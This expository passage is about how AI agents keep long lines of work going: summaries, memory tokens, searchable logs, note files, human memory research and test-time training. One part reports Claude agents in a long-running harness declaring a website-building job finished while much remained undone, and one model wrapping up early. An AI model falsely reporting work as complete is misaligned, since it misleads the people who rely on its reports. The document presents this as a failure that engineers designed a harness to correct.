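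Retained reasoning and compaction, however, contain no knowledge of the games. After OpenAI published its results, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Companies would then run under different conditions, which he thought tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

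People still confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, uses scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still an enormous improvement in about two months.

The Provider Adapter is the better guide to how long an instance can think productively, because it is closer to how people use these models. But the games are unusually easy to summarise. Their rules are few and never change, and the current screen shows most of the state, so a short summary can lose almost nothing. A large program with an unknown fault has neither of these advantages.

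### Adding learned memory to the summary

A summary in words has to choose which facts to include. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplements it with memory tokens, which are vectors in the form the model uses for its input but don't correspond to any words. A separate network reads the history and the summary and produces up to 4,096 of these tokens, which the harness places after the summary. The main model stays unchanged.

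The researchers trained the network in two stages. At first it learned to compress a passage so that the main model could repeat the text from the memory tokens alone. It then learned to supply what a summary lacks. For a recorded history, the researchers compared the main model's predictions of the next response when it had the full history with its predictions when it had only the summary and the memory tokens, and adjusted the network to shrink the difference:

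loss = Σⱼ wⱼ · D(qⱼ ‖ pⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here pⱼ is the model's probability distribution for token j given the full history, qⱼ is its distribution given the summary and memory, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are, and the weights wⱼ give slightly more importance to early tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model continues exactly as it would with the full history. This is close to the condition for a lossless summary, except that training covers only the continuations in the data, not every continuation the agent might encounter.

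On a test of finding claims in long document collections and citing their sources, the model scored 43.4 with the full text of about 97,000 tokens and 39.8 with a summary. Adding the memory tokens raised the score to 43.4 again, with about 5,000 positions in the window. Using the same extra space for more summary text gave no improvement, so the gain doesn't come from length alone.

The effects on agents were moderate:

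| Benchmark | Model | Summary only | With memory tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| BrowseComp | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| BrowseComp | GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| AutomationBench | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| JobBench | Qwen3.8-27B | 33.4 | 41.0 |

The Terminal-Bench gains amount to three or four tasks out of 89 in a single run, which could be luck. The results are more reliable on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, and on the last two benchmarks, which had five runs each. Agents with memory tokens also got the same output from the same tool 18% to 30% less often on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, as one would expect if they remembered more of what they had already tried.

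A practical drawback of memory tokens is that people can't read them, and each network works only with the model it was trained for. Pi's summaries are plain text, so a developer can read them, correct a false statement or hand them to a different model. If the history contains a belief like Gemini's about the Tea, the network may well carry it forward, and no one could see it by looking at the context. At the next compaction the network processes its own earlier tokens as part of the history, so its errors could accumulate as they do in written summaries.

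## Notes, files and searchable logs outside the window

A summary takes up room in the window for as long as the agent works, so it has to stay short. External memory, which consists of notes, files or logs that the harness stores outside the window, doesn't have to be short because the model reads back only the part it needs. Storage costs almost nothing, since a billion tokens of text, enough to fill GPT-6 Astra's window nearly a thousand times, fit in 4 GB.

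### Three operations and how they fail

External memory helps only if the agent writes a fact down, finds it later and reads back something that is still true. Each of these operations can fail. Take the website that times out, whose database accepts at most 50 connections:

- **The fact was never written.** The agent notes that more connections didn't help and leaves out the limit of 50.
- **The agent can't find it.** A complete log contains the limit, but only as the database's error message, "sorry, too many clients already". A search for "connection limit" won't match it.
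- **The fact is out of date.** An administrator raises the limit to 200 on Wednesday. On Thursday the agent reads Tuesday's note and plans around a limit that no longer exists.

Search can also return a record that is close to the right fact but too vague to answer the question. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a memory system was told that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When it was later asked whether she would write to the teacher from a faraway coastal resort, the search returned a vaguer record about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of no.

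Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured how common each failure is in a small model that answers questions about long conversations containing text and images. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer recovered, which let them trace 394 of 467 wrong answers to a source. Of those, 34% came from errors in finding the record, 18% from errors in writing it and 10% from errors in updating it. In the other 38%, the model had the right evidence and still answered wrongly. A frontier model would probably have a different mix, but failures that start in the memory are hard for any model to notice. When Jiang and colleagues planted errors in the records, the errors looked like ordinary evidence to the model. The planted errors led to 267 wrong answers, and restoring the one missing or false fact corrected 209 of them.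 Most of the other 58 were due to chance.

Updating a memory can destroy a good record. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a model with 0.6 billion parameters overwriting a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The 8-billion-parameter version of the same model kept the fact. A memory that only adds entries avoids this problem, but it keeps old values alongside new ones. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent with such a memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent with a plausible old note may rely on it instead of looking up the current facts, as an agent without notes has to do.

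### Curated notes and complete logs

An agent that takes notes has to guess what will matter, as it does when writing a summary. But notes stay the same until the agent edits them, whereas each compaction rewrites everything the previous one kept. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments on how well its models choose what to record. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives details of one in which Claude models played the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. Over 10,000 steps, the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files about battles, items and characters. Many soon went out of date, the model spent much of its later effort searching them, and it won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategy, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game.

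The newer models are also much better players, so it's unclear from the badges how much the better notes helped. Telling a model to record only its failures, instead of letting it choose what to write, reduced the benefit it got from memory.

A wrong note can mislead an agent for as long as a wrong summary can. In one of the Pokémon runs, Claude noted the wrong position for a building, and kept walking into the same trap and going in circles. Anthropic's remedy, called dreaming, has a model reread the notes between sessions, together with the logs of past sessions, and correct what doesn't match. In this case it found the mistake, and Claude later got through that part of the game. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, the process writes a new set of notes and leaves the old set untouched, so a developer can reject the result.

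Dreaming requires a saved log, because the notes alone contain no evidence that one of them is wrong. It would have helped less with Gemini's false belief about the Tea, because nothing in the record of that game contradicted the belief.

A complete log seems to add little in ordinary programming, though it should help more in debugging. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports no benefit on software tasks from letting agents search their old sessions, provided they had other sources of context. The finding goes against the author's own interest, since the author's company had built a product around such searches. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a half-finished program preserves most of the progress.

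Organising the material in advance can help when an answer draws on many documents. On 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with search and linked notes organised by topic, and 53% with search alone, according to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post. The eight-point gap is weak evidence because the test had only 25 questions. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the linked notes brought no clear gain, and building them takes computing power.

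### GrepMem

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tests how well an agent can work with the simplest possible memory. Its system, GrepMem, is named after grep, a Unix command that prints every line of a file that matches a pattern. The harness adds each message, tool result and summary to a plain-text log and never deletes anything. Compaction works as usual, and after the first compaction the model can also search the log. A pattern such as "timed out|too many clients" finds every line that contains either phrase. The search returns ten matches at a time, each with a neighbouring line and the turn it came from. It can also return only the number of matches.

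GrepMem doesn't need an index or a second model, but the agent has to think of the right search words. It also lists matches oldest first, so an outdated value appears before its replacement.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Each copy managed its context differently, and all had a window of only 32,768 tokens. Of the 4,000 training tasks, 70% were single research questions, 15% were sets of three questions and 15% were streams of synthetic records. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so the model had to learn when to search and what to put in a summary.

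In the main test, ContextBench, the agent reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records a little at a time and then answers 24 questions. For some, it must give the exact value stored under a key. For others, it must find or count entries in a service log. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Method | Exact values | Log entries and counts | Three research questions at once | Tokens per ContextBench stream |
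|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 2.11 million |
| Hiding old tool results | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 2.41 million |
| Notepad, archive and message search | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 8.60 million |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 2.51 million |

GrepMem scored 95% to 97% on ContextBench, and the methods that discard text scored at most 21%. Those methods could hardly have done better, because the longest streams are about 30 times the size of the window and no summary that fits can preserve every value. The third method is a more informative comparison because it also keeps all the text. It imitates MemGPT, an earlier memory system in which the model maintains a notepad and an archive. It matched GrepMem on exact values but got only half the log questions right, probably because its search counts whole messages instead of lines. It also used 3.4 times as many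 tokens as GrepMem, which used 19% more than summaries alone.

The training included streams much like those in the test, but this explains only part of the result, because the untrained model already scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on the log questions with GrepMem.

The research result is much less reliable. GrepMem leads summaries by 8.8 points mostly because the summarising model got worse in training, falling from 45.2% to 38.1%. Before training, the summarising model was ahead of GrepMem, which scored 40.9%. Yang and colleagues also report that scores moved by several points from one checkpoint to the next.

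On another test, with questions about the recorded runs of other agents, GrepMem scored 46.1% and summaries scored 45.2%. That difference could be chance, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of the questions were about causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. So a searchable log is worth the extra tokens when a later step depends on an exact detail that looked unimportant at the time, such as the limit of 50 connections.

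### Notes and logs in use

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with an experimental Codex setting that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing its context into a single summary. OpenAI says compaction can drop details such as why a fix failed. Earlier windows also stay searchable, so Astra can find an old requirement or test result missing from its notes. The search matters because Astra's notes alone did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 than retained reasoning with compaction. With search available, the notes can be brief reminders, and the agent can look up the exact wording.

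Anthropic approached the same problem a year earlier with ordinary files. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed when it worked through many context windows with compaction and a brief instruction, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole site at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next window began with undocumented, half-working code. Later in the project, an instance would see that much of the site already worked and declare the job finished.

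The remedy starts with a special first session that writes no features. It sets up several things that every later instance can use:

- A feature list breaks the request into more than 200 checkable items, each with test steps. One is that a user can open a new chat, type a question and see a response. Every item starts out marked as failing, so a new instance can see what remains to be done.
- A progress file holds a log of what each instance has done.
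- A commit history, kept by the version-control program Git, stores successive versions of the code with a short message about each.
- A script sets up the working environment.

Each later session makes some progress, updates the files and leaves the code in good order. The harness deals with all three failures of memory: the prompt makes the agent write notes, the files are always in the same place, and the test steps let an instance check whether an item marked as working still works. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic found that its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer.

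Whether each session needed a fresh window depended on the model. In a March 2026 follow-up, an Anthropic engineer explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early when it estimated that its window was almost full. Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a new instance from a handoff file did. The problem was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets and relied on compaction. The agents still used files to agree on what to build and to pass on bug reports.

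How much a model gains from notes also depends on the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported a test on Slay the Spire, a card game in which a defeat sends the player back to the beginning. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. If the files raised Opus 4.8's result by 5 points, for example, they raised Fable 5's by 15, whatever the two models scored to begin with. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often, but that figure reflects skill at the game as well as skill at using notes.

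An earlier test shows how much notes help beyond clearing the context window. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, on its own set of search tasks, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and combining this with a file-based memory tool improved it by 39%. Performance was therefore about 8% higher with the memory tool than with clearing alone.

### What a limited window does and doesn't limit

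In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a small, fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol from the tape. That symbol and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough tape and time. One universal machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so 30 rules describe it completely.

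A language model by itself is more limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a window of a million tokens can hold at most about 2 MB of information. The model therefore can't do a job that requires it to remember 10 MB of arbitrary data. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that external memory removes this limit. He connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that it could read and write, and designed prompts that made it exactly simulate the 15-state machine without changing its weights. So a limited window doesn't by itself set a maximum length for a line of work.

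*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the construction needs an outside program to pass text between the model and the memory. That weakens it as a claim about the model alone, but every agent already has such a program, its harness. A more serious problem is that universality implies little about what a model can usefully do. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even language models with random weights are universal, though they can't write a sentence. A universal machine also needs a huge number of steps to do anything interesting, and every step must be right, so one error in a thousand steps would soon make the simulation worthless.

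In practice the window limits how much the agent can consider together in one step. Many jobs that seem to need everything at once can do without it. A computer can sort a file much larger than its memory by sorting pieces and merging them. Other jobs split badly. Suppose an agent has N = 10 million tokens of notes and wants to find any two passages that contradict each other, however they are worded. With a window of W = 1 million tokens, it can divide the notes into 20 blocks of 500,000 and load them two at a time. There are 190 pairs, so it has to read 190 million tokens, which would cost about $1,520 at Claude Fable 5.2's uncached price. In general the reading comes to roughly

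2N² / W

tokens, so doubling the window halves the work, and doubling the notes quadruples it. The agent can avoid most of this if it knows what to search for. But an unsuspected contradiction gives it no search term, and it may not occur to the agent to look.

Moving text in and out of the window also costs money. At Claude Fable 5.2's cached rate, keeping a 2,000-token passage in the window costs 0.04 cents a turn. Fetching it from a file takes an extra turn, which costs about 10 cents for the history and 2 cents for the passage when the window holds 500,000 tokens of history. Keeping the passage is therefore cheaper unless the agent can go about 300 turns without it. The saving from external memory comes from the large amount of text the agent never needs again. Moving 300,000 tokens of finished work into a log saves 6 cents on every later turn and leaves less old text to distract the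 model.

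## How human researchers keep a line of thought going for years

An AI agent needs notes once its work outgrows a context window of about a million tokens. People need them much sooner because they can hold only a few items in mind. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated the limit at about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, such as a digit, a word or a familiar phrase. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed later evidence and put the limit at three to five. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who are kept from silently repeating a list recall about three chunks, whether each chunk is a single word or a pair of words they have learned together. Psychologists still argue about how to measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts, but they agree that it is small.

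Working memory is too small to hold a whole research problem, yet the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent eight years on one theorem and Charles Darwin spent more than twenty on one theory. They kept most of their work in long-term memory, on paper or with other people, and needed only a few pieces of it in mind at any moment.

### Chunks and long-term memory

A chunk has no fixed size, so people can fit more into working memory by learning larger ones. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) showed this with a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Chase and Simon filmed them and counted a pause of two seconds or more between pieces as a break between chunks.

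| | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Size of the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had done better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because his memory was better in general. More than three quarters of his chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

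Chase and Simon proposed that a chess player's short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to find the chunk's contents in long-term memory. An agent does something similar when it keeps a file name in its context window and opens the file when needed. But the player needs years of practice to build up these chunks. The usual estimate is that a master knows some 50,000 patterns.

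They had predicted that all players would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more, and his 7.7 is well above Cowan's limit. They suspected that he was organising chunks into larger structures, or working out where some pieces ought to be. In later experiments players usually recalled no more than three chunks, which fits Cowan's limit better, and some of the masters' chunks had as many as 15 pieces.

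Chess players who do something unrelated for half a minute before rebuilding a position forget little of it, which would be surprising if the labels sat in short-term memory, where a distracting task should wipe them out. To explain this, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in their 1995 theory of long-term working memory that skilled people store new information in long-term memory within seconds, attached to cues that they keep in mind, and can retrieve it almost as quickly as if they had never stopped thinking about it. Ordinary reading works this way too. A reader who has to do sums in the middle of a story takes a fraction of a second longer to read the next sentence and understands the rest as well as before.

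In the best-known demonstration, a student with an ordinary memory span of seven digits practised for more than 200 hours, until he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner who remembered groups of digits as race times and arranged the groups in a hierarchy. The skill applied only to the material he had practised on, and his span for letters was still about six.

Psychologists disagree about the details. Delaney (2018) compares long-term working memory theory with template theory, in which experts store information quickly by filling slots in patterns they already know, and argues that long-term working memory still needs models that make precise predictions. In Kellogg's experiments in *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production*, students wrote about baseball, and their knowledge of the game and their general verbal ability contributed separately to how well they wrote. This counted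 against one argument for the theory. Both theories explain how an expert can form new long-term memories in seconds, which lets a researcher go to lunch in the middle of an argument and pick it up again afterwards.

### Breaks and sleep

Putting a problem aside, which psychologists call incubation, can also help, but the famous stories about it are unreliable. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, notes that the stories of Kekulé discovering the benzene ring and Coleridge composing "Kubla Khan" in dreams have both proved false.

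Experiments on taking breaks are more trustworthy. Typically one group works on a problem, does something else for a while and returns to it, while a control group works for the same total time without a break. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 such studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit of 0.39 standard deviations, which raises that share to about 65%. The two analyses reached different conclusions about whether a demanding task during the break reduces the benefit. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after longer preparation.

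Part of the benefit of a break probably comes from forgetting. In one experiment that Gilhooly describes, people got word problems with misleading hints, and after a break they were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten the hints. An agent can get a similar benefit from a fresh context window, and clearing old searches helped the search agents that Xia and colleagues tested. But Gilhooly also found that a break helped when it came straight after the instructions, before anyone had time to adopt a wrong approach. He takes this as evidence that people work on problems unconsciously during breaks. A model can't do that, because it computes nothing while it isn't processing text.

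Sleep matters mainly because it turns fragile new memories into lasting ones, a process called consolidation. Whether it also produces solutions is much less clear:

- Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, review a number task with a hidden shortcut. About 20% of people normally find it, and a night's sleep tripled that share.
- Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, had people judge the direction of moving dots, whose colour began, unannounced, to give away the answer. After a 20-minute break, 24 of the 28 people who had reached a deeper stage of light sleep discovered this, compared with 10 of the 18 who had stayed awake. An earlier study had found the opposite for that stage, with a benefit only from the very lightest sleep.
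- Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, found no benefit among 77 people.
- Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, asked how a stone could land in the sky. (It is a hopscotch square, which French children call the sky.) After 90 minutes, 4 of 20 people who had stayed awake solved the riddle, and 6 of 64 who had napped.

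Sleep seems to help people notice patterns in tasks they have practised many times, but to do little to help them solve a riddle they are stuck on. Over a project of several years, memory consolidation during sleep probably helps far more than the occasional insight, because it happens every night.

### Paper and other people

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but Otto can use the notebook to find the museum either way. Because he trusts it automatically, though, he will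 go to the wrong street if he copied the address down wrongly. Claude made a similar mistake in Pokémon, where it kept walking into the same trap because it had recorded a building in the wrong place in its notes.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a navigation team fixes the position of a US Navy ship near land. Some sailors sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone, one writes them in a log, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. No single sailor does the whole calculation, and the work continues when individual sailors leave, because much of the knowledge is in the instruments, the chart and the routine.

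### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Andrew Wiles heard that Ken Ribet had shown that it would follow from a modern conjecture about two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms. Wiles dropped his other research, and according to NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) he spent the first two years looking for a strategy. The first step, finding a way to count the objects he needed to compare, took him three years.

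In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, Wiles says that he woke up with the problem, thought about it all day and was still thinking about it when he went to sleep. He could hardly have held the whole argument in mind at once, but an idea such as a Galois representation, which a student would need months to learn, was probably a single chunk to him. He had learned many of these ideas before he began. The Abel Prize (2016) biography calls it a twist of fate that the problem required two subjects he had specialised in.

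Andrew Wiles kept his calculations on paper, worked without a computer, and took a pencil on his walks by the lake in case he had an idea. He also relied on books and journals. In May 1993, a sentence about a 19th-century construction in a research paper he was reading showed him how to finish his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Andrew Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and for most of that time he told only his wife, because he thought spectators would ruin his concentration. After he announced the proof on 23 June 1993, Nick Katz, one of the reviewers, emailed him questions, according to the magazine Nautilus. Wiles answered them one by one until late August, when an answer failed to satisfy the reviewers. Katz had found a gap in a crucial part of the argument. Wiles told NOVA that the error was so subtle he had missed it completely.

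Wiles spent another year on the repair and brought in his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he went back to the failed method to work out exactly why it failed. He realised that the obstacle was what he needed to complete an approach based on Iwasawa theory that he had abandoned three years before. To see this he had to remember how the older approach had failed. A summary that read only "tried Iwasawa theory, didn't work" would have been as misleading as the line an agent was given that more database connections didn't help.

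### Darwin's notebooks

Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in July 1837. He arrived at natural selection in the autumn of 1838, wrote a 35-page sketch in 1842 and expanded it to about 230 pages in 1844. He then spent much of eight years on barnacles and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

Darwin needed a filing system to return to subjects after long gaps. He explains in his autobiography that he indexed the passages relevant to his work at the back of each book he owned, and kept notes in 30 to 40 labelled portfolios. Before starting on a subject, he went through the indexes and took out the right portfolios. He also made it a rule to write down at once any fact or thought that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot these more easily than favourable ones. Summaries of an agent's work also tend to lose this kind of information, which Darwin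 recorded before judging whether it mattered.

In July 1844 Darwin wrote a handoff, a letter asking his wife Emma, if he died suddenly, to spend £400 on publishing the essay and to find an editor to improve it. The editor would get his marked books and the scraps in his portfolios, and Emma would help decipher the scraps. So he believed that a competent naturalist could finish the work from the essay and the notes, but would need help understanding the notes.

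### What stopping and restarting costs

Even a short interruption slows down someone who still remembers the work. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. The programmer started editing code again within a minute of coming back in only 10% of the sessions, and in 93% the programmer looked at other parts of the code before making a change.

A more famous figure comes from a 2005 study of office workers by Gloria Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris, who found that people took about 25 minutes to return to an interrupted task. They spent most of that time on other work, typically two other tasks, though journalists often present the figure as the time it takes to regain concentration.

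Handing work to someone else takes far more time. Wiles estimated that a mathematician would need two or three months of close study just to understand the error in his proof, even with the manuscript. A fresh instance is in that mathematician's position, since it has the documents but no memory of producing them. But it can read the 150-page proof in seconds. At around 700 tokens a page, the proof is about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's context window. How well the instance understands the argument depends mostly on what it already knows.

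### From people to models

People's success with so little working memory is the basis of an argument that small context windows don't matter much:

1. People can pursue one problem for years.
2. They can hold only three to five chunks in mind at once.
3. So a small working memory doesn't prevent a long line of work.
4. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, far more than a person can.
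5. So a limited window doesn't prevent a model from sustaining a long line of work.

The facts about people are well established. The size comparison between working memory and a context window is inexact, because one of Wiles's chunks could stand for an entire theory, and nobody can convert that into tokens. Unlike working memory, a context window keeps text word for word for as long as the run lasts, though the model may overlook most of it. Still, a model clearly has more room for raw information than a person does.

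The step from people to models is the weak point, because it assumes that models have whatever else lets people work for so long. Most importantly, models may lack a long-term memory that changes as they work, since their weights ordinarily stay fixed.

Henry Molaison's case suggests how much this matters. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could repeat about as many digits as anyone else, hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He would reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. His working memory and old knowledge would not have been enough to do what Wiles did. He could still learn some new skills, such as tracing a star while looking in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. A model with fixed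 weights can't retain even new skills from one context window to the next.

The comparison understates a model's memory in one respect, since Molaison lost track within minutes, while a model can keep a full day's work in its window and also has notes. But notes capture only a small part of what a person learns. If Wiles thought for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, at the speed of speech (about 150 words a minute), he would have produced some 200 million tokens in seven years, enough to fill GPT-6 Astra's window about 190 times. The published proof is about one two-thousandth as long. His private papers preserved some of the rest, but much of it survived only as changes in what he knew and noticed.

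How far notes could make up for this depends on the kind of learning. Notes work very well for facts, decisions and failed attempts, and are better than human memory if the agent writes them as promptly as Darwin did. They can also explain new concepts, because a model can use a definition it has just read. If a project's new ideas filled a 300-page handbook of about 200,000 tokens, keeping it in Claude Fable 5.2's context window would cost four cents a turn at the cached rate.

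Notes are a poor way to store perceptual skill. Describing a chess master's 50,000 patterns in 20 tokens each would take a million tokens, enough to fill the context window. A beginner who had that list still couldn't see a position as a master does. A researcher's sense of which approach looks promising is probably a similar skill, and few researchers could write it down.

Training has already given models a large vocabulary of patterns in most fields, as Wiles's years as a student gave him Iwasawa theory, so their notes need to supply only what is new to the project. In a debugging job, that is mostly facts about one system, and good notes could cover nearly all of it. Models should be at the greatest disadvantage in research that develops its own concepts over years, because a person gets better at using those concepts every month, while a model with fixed weights has to learn them again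 from its notes in every new context window.

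## Updating a model's weights while it works

Developers could update a model's weights as it works, so that it doesn't have to relearn things. Researchers call this continual learning, in which a system improves from its own experience while keeping the useful abilities it already had. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, uses the term more broadly, to include agents that update only their notes or other parts of their harness. The dispute over whether today's models lack something essential is mostly about learning that changes the weights.

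Suppose an agent has worked for three months on a payment system that stores every amount in cents. If that rule is in its notes, the agent has to load it, notice that it applies and follow it, and the rule takes up room in every context window. If training has put the rule into the weights, the model is most likely to write amounts in cents without a note. One rule fits easily in a note, but a human colleague picks up thousands of small preferences in three months and writes few of them down.

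Dwarkesh Patel (2025), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions get.

Exact details, though, are better kept in the context window. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) points out that attention is designed for nearly lossless recall, while training compresses information and leaves out many details, much as human memory does. An agent that updates its weights should still keep its error codes in a file.

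### Training on the text in the window

Test-time training means updating a model on the input it has just received, before it answers. In the simplest version the training text is the context itself. The model predicts each token of the context from the ones before it, and its weights θ move a small step in the direction that would have made those predictions better:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

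θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, n the number of predictions, η the size of the step and ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Developers use essentially the same rule to train a model initially, but they choose its weights to work well as they stand, not after a few more steps. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* fixes this with meta-learning. During the original training, the model takes small steps on every sequence as it would on a test input, and the developer then adjusts the starting weights θ₀ to lower the loss after those steps. With a single step, the developer minimises L(θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀)).

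*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) compares this kind of training with letting a model think for longer. On tasks with long inputs, extra thinking tokens soon stopped helping, and a little training on the context was a better use of the same computing power. The paper attributes the plateau to attention being spread more thinly over long inputs. The result suggests that some plateaus come from limits on what the model can extract from its context, not from too few thinking tokens.

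Training can also adjust the KV cache instead of the weights. In *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small cache for each document to imitate the full one. At 1/32 of the full cache's size, it scored 96.7% on the retrieval test RULER, compared with 40.0% for an earlier compression method. This gives the model a compact memory of a document but doesn't teach it a new skill.

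### An adapter trained on recent attempts

To learn skills, a model has to train on what worked. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a study from Apple and the University of California San Diego, did this with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. An adapter leaves each large matrix W of the model as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

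If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, the setting in the study, B and A together contain 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many, and only these change. The procedure for each task runs as follows:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. A grader gives attempt i a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts to get each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.
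4. It changes B and A so as to increase

 Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ)

 where ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t in attempt i divided by the old one. Tokens from better-than-average attempts become more likely. The clip removes the reward for moving any probability by much more than a fraction ε in one round.
5. The agent tries again with the new adapter, and carries the adapter on to the next task.

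If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the adapter learns nothing. The method therefore helps least on problems the agent can't yet solve at all, which are the ones where a long project most needs help.

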